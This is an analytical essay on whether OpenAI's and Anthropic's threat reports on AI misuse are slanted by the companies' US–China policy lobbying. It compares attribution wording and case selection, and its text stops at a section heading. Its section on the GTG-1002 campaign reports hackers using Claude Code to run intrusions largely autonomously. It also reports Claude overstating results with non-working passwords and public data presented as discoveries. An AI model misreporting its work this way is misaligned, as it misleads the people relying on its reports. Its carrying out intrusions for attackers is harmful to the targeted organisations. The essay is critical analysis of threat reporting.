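# Do AI Companies' Threat Reports Serve Their US–China Policy Agendas?

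## The companies' threat reports and their positions on China

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, both publish threat reports, which describe how people misused their AI models and what the company did about it. The reports cover hackers, propagandists and scammers from several countries, often including China. Both companies also lobby the US government on China. They want it to keep China from getting advanced chips, and OpenAI has also cited the rivalry with China to argue for looser copyright rules and regulation in the US. Critics suspect that the lobbying shapes the reports. Defenders respond that the companies hedge their claims, that outsiders have confirmed some of those claims, and that a company gains little by disclosing that its product helped a spy.

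### What a threat report contains

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion, usually through fake accounts), surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams, and distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024.

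Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Because the company picked the cases for their interest and not as a sample, they can't be used to estimate what share of misuse comes from China. The report's page counts, about forty for influence operations and four for scams, don't show how common each is either. The report also covers countries other than China. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, led with an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

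The companies can see evidence that outsiders can't, because ChatGPT and Claude run on servers the companies own or rent. Their investigators can look at an operator's prompts and the model's answers, along with the account's email address or phone number, internet addresses and payment details. They can sometimes read a plan in the operator's own words before the operator acts on it. A security firm called in after a break-in has only the traces the intruder left, and readers of a threat report have even less, just a summary, some excerpts and a conclusion. A company can narrow this gap by publishing indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that let outsiders search their own records for the same attacker. These traces are better evidence that an attack took place than of who ordered it.

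The reports also miss activity on downloaded open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such a model, and the company that made it doesn't see the prompts. If an operator switches from Claude to one of these models, Anthropic can no longer see what the operator is doing or include it in its reports.

Attribution, the judgement of who was behind an operation, varies in strength. In the weakest form, investigators name only a place, saying the activity "likely originated in China". Prompts in Chinese, activity during Beijing working hours and familiar internet addresses all suggest this, but none proves much alone, because plenty of Chinese speakers live elsewhere and users in China, where neither company offers its service, routinely disguise their location. "State-sponsored" is a much stronger claim, that a government directed or paid for the work. To support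 it, investigators need evidence that the user was not a criminal or a patriotic volunteer, such as a request for help with a report to an official superior. In the strongest form, they name the ministry, police bureau, firm or person responsible.

An analyst's confidence in an attribution is separate from how specific the attribution is. An analyst can be nearly certain which country is responsible and only guessing at the agency. In its September report, Anthropic refers to "suspected state-sponsored groups" and gives hackers internal labels so that it can track them without having to say who employs them.

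### OpenAI and "democratic AI"

Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, set out the company's position on 13 March 2025 in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The submission's central contrast is between "democratic AI" and "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). OpenAI defines democratic AI by a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct the tools as they see fit within common safety standards, and a bar on governments using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states.

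Lehane's main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had startled the industry that January. He rated R1 as "at best on par with several US models" but saw a danger in the Chinese government's power over the company. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and argued that the party could compel it to manipulate its models and that Chinese law obliges it to hand over user data. He offered no evidence of a subsidy. "State-controlled" is a claim comparable to "state-sponsored" in a threat report, and OpenAI made it here without giving a level of confidence.

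On trade, OpenAI asked the government to sort countries into three tiers. China and a few countries aligned with it would be in the bottom tier, where they would have no access to democratic AI systems and would face strict export controls. These are US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment. OpenAI also wanted American diplomats to coordinate bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips, in top-tier countries. Its proposal on Chinese models is softer, saying that security requirements for data centers in those countries "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". The same chapter also asks the government to end the caps on how much computing power friendly countries may buy.

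The China argument then does a lot of domestic work:

- **State laws.** Legislators in US states had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI wanted federal law to shield companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal program. Its reasoning was that states can enforce their laws on American firms more easily than on Chinese ones, so the burden helps China.
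- **Copyright.** Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whatever the law says, OpenAI argued, so American developers need the same material under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without a license. Without it, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Four of the five proposals in the short summary that OpenAI (2025) posted the same day mention the People's Republic of China (PRC) by name. In the full text, Lehane also made a smaller request, asking the government to give AI companies classified threat intelligence on hostile states, with Chinese economic espionage as the example. If the government agreed, the companies' investigators could base their threat reports partly on secret material that readers could not examine.

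The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, saw all this as protectionism. In its view, OpenAI wants to be a national champion, and "alignment with democratic values" means "using our product". The group pointed out that OpenAI lists free competition among its principles but was asking the state to keep a competitor out. It also disputed the facts, writing that DeepSeek is not state-subsidized, that the state does not control its use, and that OpenAI had conflated DeepSeek's model, which users can download and modify, with its app, which runs from China.

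That last distinction is valid, because China cannot use a law on user data to obtain prompts typed into a copy of R1 on a server in Ohio. Any flaw deliberately planted in the model, however, would be in the downloaded copy too. The group gave no more evidence of the subsidy than OpenAI had. It also overstated the request by writing that OpenAI "calls for" banning Chinese models throughout the top tier, leaving out the word "could" and the mention of data centers.

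In Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, the technology columnist Casey Newton argued more narrowly that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. OpenAI wanted a fair-use ruling, and Meta wanted the freedom to give its models away. Lehane's cover letter supports this. In it, he describes the proposals as derived from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, or in the case of copyright as an update to it. OpenAI had published the Blueprint a week before R1 came out, so R1 cannot have been the original reason for the proposals, though they may still be good ones and a new rival may strengthen the case for them.

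Newton, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, found that the company also used DeepSeek to support its policy argument. In its submission, Anthropic cited tests in which DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, and used them to argue that the government should be able to test new models quickly.

### Anthropic and the chips

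Anthropic's position on China is mostly about hardware. On 29 January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that controls on chip exports had become more important. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model had just helped lower the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia by about 17%, and the controls looked pointless if a Chinese company could match American models at low cost.

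Amodei first argues that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the industry trend. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year, by his guess about fourfold. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2024 for a few tens of millions of dollars, so by the end of the year an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper to train. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, was also somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he estimated should lower the cost by another factor of about two. Together, these factors predict a cost roughly eight times lower than Sonnet's, and the $6 million that DeepSeek reported did not beat that prediction. R1 itself impressed him less. It added a stage of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which was then so new that small sums bought large gains and several companies could do it. Amodei wrote that the new element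 was a Chinese company being the first to show the expected savings. Outsiders can't easily check his arithmetic, because he withheld Sonnet's exact cost and the factor of two is his own estimate.

The second step in Amodei's argument is that companies spend the savings from cheaper training on smarter models. He therefore expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by steering more talent and money into military uses. If it did not, the US and its allies would lead alone, perhaps for a long time, because AI helps to build better AI. Amodei argued that chip controls would determine which of these happened. He did not think DeepSeek's reported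 50,000 chips refuted this, because a hundred billion dollars' worth of hardware, unlike a billion dollars' worth, could not be smuggled.

Amodei was far milder about DeepSeek than Lehane would be six weeks later. "I don't see DeepSeek themselves as adversaries," he wrote. He saw them as curious researchers who had to answer to an authoritarian government, and he added in a footnote that the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in medicine or science. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he said that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable lab, and that DeepSeek's future depended on how many chips it could get.

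Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as the essay, drew the opposite lesson from the same events. It argued that scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding China up while costing American firms sales. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, raised a different problem, that China could steal the first such models. Its author acknowledged that China might still lack the chips to run them at scale.

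In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused to serve users in China, also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are more than half Chinese-owned, directly or through intermediaries. The ban cost Anthropic revenue, which counts against the view that its position on China is purely commercial. But it also shut out firms that might have used Claude to build a competitor.

In January 2025, Amodei declined to take a position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Anthropic took a harder tone in *2028* (2026), a policy paper dated 14 May and subtitled "Two scenarios for global AI leadership". Anthropic still credits Chinese labs with world-class talent, but it attributes their closeness to the frontier largely to smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts, which it calls "systematic industrial espionage".

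In the paper's good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the norms for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and the CCP uses them for repression at home and hacking abroad. Anthropic thinks the good scenario is within reach because of the hardware gap. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It asks Washington for tighter chip controls with better enforcement, measures against distillation, and promotion of American AI abroad. The measures against distillation include helping American labs share threat intelligence with one another and with the government. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has therefore made the information that threat reports are based on part of its policy program.

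Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that seven of the paper's premises are unfounded. He complains that Anthropic always predicts transformative AI in about two years. Amodei's essay expected it in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper expects it in 2028. Ding says Anthropic also assumes that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years", whereas his historical research found that electricity took decades to change armed forces. He argues that China is not especially good at adopting technology, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the US rate. He also objects that the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI leaves out existing cases such as the American startup Perplexity, which offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

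These objections matter for policy because if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls achieve little in the short run, and China has time to build a chip industry that American rules can't restrict.

Ding's argument about adoption has held up better than his jab about timelines. A reader's comment under his post faulted him for dismissing the possibility that AI would soon speed up its own development, and by September Amodei was reporting that this had begun across the industry. But faster invention does not by itself make an army or a bank reorganize faster, and history supports Ding on this point. He also writes that many of the people best placed to criticize the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

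*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic was still urging tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each AI company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarized the accompanying China measures as selling China no powerful chips or chip-making equipment and cracking down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the third step as working with China on safety "while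 also holding the line on export controls".

Near the start of the September essay containing his policy proposal, Amodei links to the threat report that Anthropic had released two days earlier. He cites it as evidence that people misuse AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, in a passage about risk in general that does not mention China.

The reaction in China focused on money and power. People's Daily Online ran an article from the state-run Global Times under the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried a copy titled *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), in which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that Amodei wants to protect his company from cheap and fast-improving Chinese open models. State media have their own side to defend, but others share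 their distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

### The charge against the reports

All of these critics attack the lobbying. The Internet Governance Project and Platformer were writing about a submission to the White House, Ding about a policy paper, and the Chinese commentators about an essay and the company behind it. None of them shows that a threat report is wrong, or even slanted. The charge that the companies' policy goals distort the reports is a further one, and it bundles together three claims:

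1. **Selection and framing.** The companies' interests affect which cases they publish and how they present them. Every case could be accurate and the collection could still mislead, if comparable operations from other countries stayed in the files or got a duller headline.
2. **Attribution.** The companies name a Chinese culprit more firmly than their evidence allows, for example by writing "state-sponsored" where they can show only that someone worked from China.
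3. **Policy.** The companies draw conclusions that their findings do not support. A sound report of a hacker in China who used Claude through a false account is a reason to check accounts more carefully. It takes several more steps to make it a reason to restrict chips.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Testing the selection claim requires a comparison across countries and over time. The attribution claim depends on the wording of particular reports and on what outsiders could confirm. The policy claim depends on whether a finding supports the specific measure a company wants. Both companies plainly have a motive, which is a reason to investigate but does not show whether any of the three claims is true.

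## How OpenAI chooses and frames its cases about China

OpenAI published its first threat report in February 2024, almost a year before its Economic Blueprint. Comparing that report with later ones can therefore show whether OpenAI chose different cases, or blamed China more or less confidently, when its policy language changed.

### "Democratic AI" on the first page

In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had worked with Microsoft to close the accounts of five hacking groups. It called two of them China-affiliated and tied the others to Iran, North Korea and Russia. It played down the hackers' gains, saying GPT-4 gave them little that public tools did not. The words "democratic" and "authoritarian" don't appear in the report. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) opens just as plainly,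 with the company's policies against abuse and its wish for more transparency about AI-generated content.

In February 2025, OpenAI began linking its threat reports to its lobbying in the reports' opening pages. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) opened by citing OpenAI's Economic Blueprint from the month before, and said the company's mission meant "building democratic AI" and keeping authoritarian regimes from abusing the technology. That June, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) repeated the passage almost word for word, but cited OpenAI's submission on the White House's AI Action Plan instead. The October update to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) cited the submission again and gave China a section of its own as "the example" of authoritarian abuse.

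OpenAI used the phrase inconsistently in 2026. In February, it left the phrase out of the opening of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), although the lead case was a very large Chinese operation. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. Judging by those reports, the campaign involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

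The phrase returned in June, in the second sentence of *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). It was missing again in August from *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which describes accounts in Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute. In October, OpenAI opened *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, on Russia and Iran, by referring to its earlier reports.

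OpenAI lists covert influence operations among the things that democratic AI should prevent, and Russia is not a democracy, so the phrase would have fitted in August as well as in June. OpenAI also doesn't use the phrase every time it writes about China, since it was absent in February. The company brought it back for a report about opposition to American AI infrastructure. With so few reports, a change of writer could explain this, but the pattern is also consistent with wording that follows the company's policy interests.

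The website's categories are weaker evidence. OpenAI filed the February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), under "Security" and the June one under "Global Affairs", the name of Lehane's department. But it also filed August's report on Russia under "Global Affairs", so the category isn't specific to China.

### Whether the attributions changed as well

OpenAI's attributions did not become firmer in February 2025, which suggests that the new language had not affected its investigators' judgement. A year earlier, in a joint announcement with Microsoft, OpenAI had called the Chinese hackers state-affiliated, without adding "likely". In February 2025, it wrote only that two sets of accounts "likely originated" in or appeared to come from China. The operators in one of these cases, "Peer Review", had claimed that their monitoring tool sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese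 security services. OpenAI reported this claim but said it could not verify it.

OpenAI was just as careful that June, when it reported that a user in an operation called "Sneer Review" had told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI noted that it had no independent evidence of this. A company that wanted to blame the Chinese state could have given the claim much more weight.

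OpenAI also uses its firmer language for countries other than China. In 2026 it wrote that the accounts behind the fake institute "very likely" came from Russia and that two scam networks "very likely" came from Cambodia, while the Chinese clusters in the June report only "likely" came from China. The February 2026 report mentions public reporting that Chinese gangs lead such scam operations in Cambodia, but OpenAI attributed the two networks to Cambodia.

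One sentence in the conclusion of the June 2026 report does support the critics. In it, OpenAI states that "Chinese government entities" had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, and links to its October 2025 report. In that earlier report, OpenAI had written that the accounts "appeared linked to" government entities and that the uses seemed "individual rather than institutional". By June, it had dropped the hedge and attributed the request to the entities themselves. The change is small, but OpenAI offered no new evidence for it, and critics suspect the company of strengthening its claims in this way.

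### Counting the cases

The table counts the cases in eight of OpenAI's reports. It leaves out the reports of May and October 2024.

| Report | Cases | Apparently from China | "Democratic AI" in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5 | 2 | No |
| February 2025 | 8 | 2 | Yes, citing the Economic Blueprint |
| June 2025 | 10 | 4 | Yes, citing the White House submission |
| October 2025 | 7 | 3 | Yes, citing the White House submission |
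| February 2026 | 7 | At least 2 | No |
| June 2026 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| August 2026 | 1 | 0 | No |
| October 2026 | 2 | 0 | Opens by recalling earlier reports |

China accounts for at least 15 of these 42 cases, more than any other country. Its share was already 40% in the first report, before OpenAI added the policy language, and fell to 25% in the first report that included it. The share jumped to 100% in June 2026, but that report had only two cases, and the next two reports had no Chinese cases.

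Like Anthropic's selection, these percentages don't measure how much misuse comes from China. OpenAI sees only the operators who get around its block on the country, and they have reason to disguise where they are from. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), published in November by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected users' complaints about a wave of ChatGPT bans. Shared accounts, resold access and accounts registered in low-price countries such as Turkey and Egypt seemed to be hit hardest. Someone in China who uses an account registered in Turkey or Egypt may at first appear to be from there. Other operators escape OpenAI's notice altogether by using open-weight models, as the "cyber special operations" staff reportedly did.

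Detection also depends on luck and tips. Microsoft helped find the hackers in February 2024, and a lead from Meta helped OpenAI find one probable Cambodian scam. OpenAI is more likely to find operations from the places its partners watch, and those run by people who carelessly paste their work reports into ChatGPT. What counts as a case also varies. The "cyber special operations" case began with a single account, some other cases are networks, and the October 2025 section on China covers several apparently separate users.

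OpenAI then decides what to publish. In 2024, it promised to tell the public about state-affiliated misuse "when warranted", but did not define the term. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations between January and October of that year. To find out whether OpenAI favors Chinese cases, an outsider would need to know how many operations from each country it found but did not publish.

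Research on security firms gives some reason to worry that OpenAI's commercial interests affect which cases it reports. In *A Tale of Two Cybers*, Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared the public threat reports of commercial firms with those of independent research centers. They found that the firms neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can seldom afford expensive protection, and attributed this to the firms' commercial interests. OpenAI's reports don't have the same gap, since many of the Chinese cases involve the harassment of dissidents. But OpenAI's commercial interests could lead it to neglect other kinds of cases.

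OpenAI has exposed some influence operations from countries friendly to the United States, and omitting them would be the most obvious sign of bias in its choice of cases. In May 2024 it exposed an Israeli operation run by a company called Stoic, which Meta banned from its platforms. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reported that the network had also targeted elections in India. Later that year OpenAI disrupted an operation based in Rwanda and another that tried to sway Ghana's presidential election.

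In June 2025, OpenAI named a company in the Philippines, a US treaty ally. The marketing company Comm&Sense Inc had used ChatGPT to write thousands of comments for TikTok and Facebook, mostly praising President Marcos or attacking his vice-president. This attribution was stronger than those in most of the Chinese cases, and it embarrassed supporters of a government whose help Washington wanted against Beijing. However, OpenAI didn't attribute any case in its three 2025 reports to an American group. Perhaps it found none worth reporting, but Americans also run covert campaigns and can use ChatGPT without a VPN.

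### Data centers and tariffs

The June 2026 report is the best test of whether OpenAI chooses cases that serve its policy agenda, because it is the only one of the eight reports devoted entirely to China and its subject relates to OpenAI's business.

OpenAI named the first of its two clusters "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked ChatGPT for comments that sounded like ordinary Americans. They also had it draw comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Their message was that AI data centers push up the auction price and households end up paying. The operators took their material from a genuine regional newspaper, and a set of probably fake accounts on X posted the results next to links to real news stories.

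OpenAI judged that these operators were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It did not name the company or the provinces. The report includes screenshots of the posts but no excerpts from the operators' work reports, so readers cannot check the judgement for themselves.

The cluster's other activity makes a government client more plausible, because it is hard to think of a commercial customer who would pay for it. The operators asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", though it refused to write inflammatory attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in America to encourage a former Chinese police officer to criticize the US on YouTube.

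In the second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators made comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and what they called America's drive for technological dominance. They asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out Xi Jinping. Their other requests, such as those for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowds in Shanghai, used the vocabulary of China's public security system. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI concluded that the operators were likely supporting the Communist Party's interests but couldn't establish which institution they belonged to.

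The claim that this network also targeted OpenAI is weaker. From late 2025, another group of apparently fake X accounts complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, a claim OpenAI calls "entirely false". None of them appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI had no prompts to examine and relied on their behavior on X. Some had reposted a message from the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster. Another time, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. These overlaps suggest coordination, but they could also occur if two clients rented the same fake accounts. OpenAI writes in the body of the report that the accounts were "likely" part of one network, but in the introduction it refers to "the targeting of OpenAI" without qualification.

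OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means activity on one platform with no sign that it spread further. OpenAI didn't rate "Data Center Bandwagon", though it wrote that neither campaign seemed to have won much genuine engagement. It didn't give the number of accounts or posts in either cluster. A year earlier, it had been much more precise about "Sneer Review", counting 220 comments generated for one TikTok video and putting the operation at the low end of Category Three. The October 2026 report on Russia included a Category Five operation, the first that OpenAI had disrupted at that level, as Bot Mutiny noted in *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

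### Why report a failed campaign?

OpenAI answers that the campaigns reveal intentions. It says Chinese operators were testing which arguments might turn Americans against their own AI industry, and that others may try again on a larger scale. The company compares these campaigns to one in 2022, in which a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked Lynas, a rare earths company that planned a processing plant in Texas. Both efforts targeted private companies in an industry that Beijing had made a priority in its five-year plans.

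This is a reasonable argument for publishing, since a warning issued after an operation succeeds comes too late. But the evidence also fits a less strategic reading. In one of their work reports, the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators discussed making Facebook accounts look credible by filling them with lifestyle posts and commentary on current affairs. OpenAI itself observes that foreign operators use local issues to build credibility. The operators may have posted the electricity comics to disguise accounts meant for other work, or a contractor may have chosen the topic because it was already popular. In either case, the comics would be weak evidence of Beijing's plans for American data centers. The published evidence doesn't settle which reading is right.

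OpenAI has a stake in the debate over data centers because it needs them to train and run its models. According to The Next Web (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of American projects in 2025, worth more than $150 billion in potential investment. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* cited a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities. In its report, OpenAI calls AI infrastructure a foundation of US technological leadership and economic growth but doesn't mention that the company itself depends on new data centers.

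Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also backs a political fund tied to Build American AI, an AI industry advocacy group. The group is separate from OpenAI, and its campaigning is not evidence of how OpenAI's investigators pick their cases.

Despite this stake, OpenAI makes its caveats unusually prominent. It calls the debate about data centers legitimate in its second paragraph, and says in the introduction that it found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate had existed before the operation and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded. OpenAI probably would not have had him tell reporters this if it only wanted to discredit its opponents.

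OpenAI describes the accounts as "claiming" that data centers raise electricity prices but never says whether they do. TechSpot objected to the word, citing Bloomberg's finding that prices had risen by up to 267% in areas near data centers. It added that a skeptic would expect OpenAI to want people to see opposition to data centers as a Chinese campaign. A covert influence operation can spread true claims, because the deception is about who is speaking. If OpenAI had said so, the report would have been harder to use against real protesters.

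Much of the press coverage was less careful than OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) had a headline that conflicted with the finding that most posts got little or no engagement. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to feed claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), however, reported near the top that the campaigns seemed to have failed.

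Few specialists criticized the report itself. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, doubted its importance more than its accuracy. In Al Jazeera's *OpenAI says China-based actors stoking opposition to AI data centres*, he questioned whether China would use OpenAI's chatbot if it were serious about swaying the debate with chatbots. OpenAI also noted the irony and wrote that it couldn't determine why the operators chose an American model.

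Experts who spoke to WIRED for *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted that China pays for the protests, as some data center investors and right-wing officials claim. OpenAI had not made this bolder claim. Two of them, Chan and Webster, also pointed out that Chinese actors had deliberately amplified other homegrown American disputes, including the protests over Gaza.

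## Whether Anthropic's attribution to Chinese state hackers can be checked

In most of its attributions to China, OpenAI says at most that the activity "likely originated" there. Anthropic made a much stronger claim on 13 November 2025, when it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a hacking campaign run largely by Claude. It described the campaign in a thirteen-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

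Anthropic had detected the operation in mid-September. The hackers, whom it labeled GTG-1002, had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to attack about 30 targets. These included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

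Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's output often overstated its results. It sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check it. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error in the summary on its website, which had put the attack's speed at "thousands of requests per second". The hackers had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

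CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* and Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* both incorrectly state near the top that the hackers got into 30 organizations. The Fox Business article gives the correct account further down.

In its website summary, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report states this as fact without giving a confidence level, mentions China only once, and gives no reason for the attribution. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't named the targets or explained how it identified the hackers.

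### The reasons Anthropic gave later

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop several reasons for the attribution. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't reveal.

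Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a similar list on 17 December. His written statement appears in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He added that the hackers kept Chinese lunch breaks, and that the technical evidence came from the network they used to disguise their connections. No committee member asked him how Anthropic had identified the group.

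The working hours are weak evidence, because China shares a time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. A pause for a Chinese holiday would narrow the possibilities, but neither man named the holiday, and it is hard to match one to the dates. Graham said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, which puts that activity in September. Mainland China had no public holiday that month, and its National Day break began on 1 October. The hackers may have used Claude before or after the weeks Anthropic described, but readers can't tell without the logs.

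Working office hours also doesn't show who employs the hackers, and many criminals and intelligence services want to break into banks and technology companies. The strongest evidence of state sponsorship is therefore the group's overlap with earlier state hackers. But Klein didn't say which earlier groups he meant or what they had in common with this one, and separate groups can share or rent the same network.

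Anthropic's wording has also varied. In his statement, Graham called the hackers "CCP-sponsored" in some places and "affiliated with the CCP", a weaker claim, in another. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic called the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". It didn't explain "suspected", which may just be its usual phrasing, but the word fits the public evidence better than the unqualified attribution it made in November.

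Anthropic also warned in September that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", but those traits alone are now weaker evidence of a government's involvement.

### Missing indicators of compromise

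Much of the criticism from security specialists, some of it collected by the technology news site The Stack, was that they could do little with the report. Djnn, a pseudonymous specialist in offensive security, wrote that the report "smells like bullshit". Djnn argued that outsiders could verify very little because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which threat reports normally include.

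A consultant known as Kostas T complained that Anthropic had shown off what its AI could do for intruders but given defenders no indicators and no hint about attribution. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them.

Kostas T suggested that the motive was to advertise Claude, not to promote tougher policy on China, and djnn did not argue that the hackers came from somewhere else. But the missing indicators matter for the attribution too, because security firms could have used them to test Klein's best evidence. If Anthropic had published the internet addresses, the firms could have compared them with their own records of Chinese groups. File fingerprints would have helped less, since the hackers relied mostly on tools that anyone can download.

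Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but didn't want to give them to the public. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had also taken steps to share them with rival AI labs and had coordinated with the authorities.

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such details private. Publishing an address shows the hackers which part of their network investigators have found, and the address may belong to someone whose computer they hijacked. Other details can expose a victim. These reasons apply less to naming the earlier Chinese group, which would have given researchers somewhere to start checking the attribution.

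Private sharing still provides some check on the attribution. If the recipients included firms that track Chinese hackers, those firms could have spotted a mistake, and Anthropic had to expect that they might. But the public doesn't know what evidence the recipients each got or what they concluded from it.

Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work is also hard to check. Anthropic said it based the figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it didn't publish the calculation. The figure also leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and was done by people. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but complained that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to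 step in.

### Why Chinese hackers would use Claude

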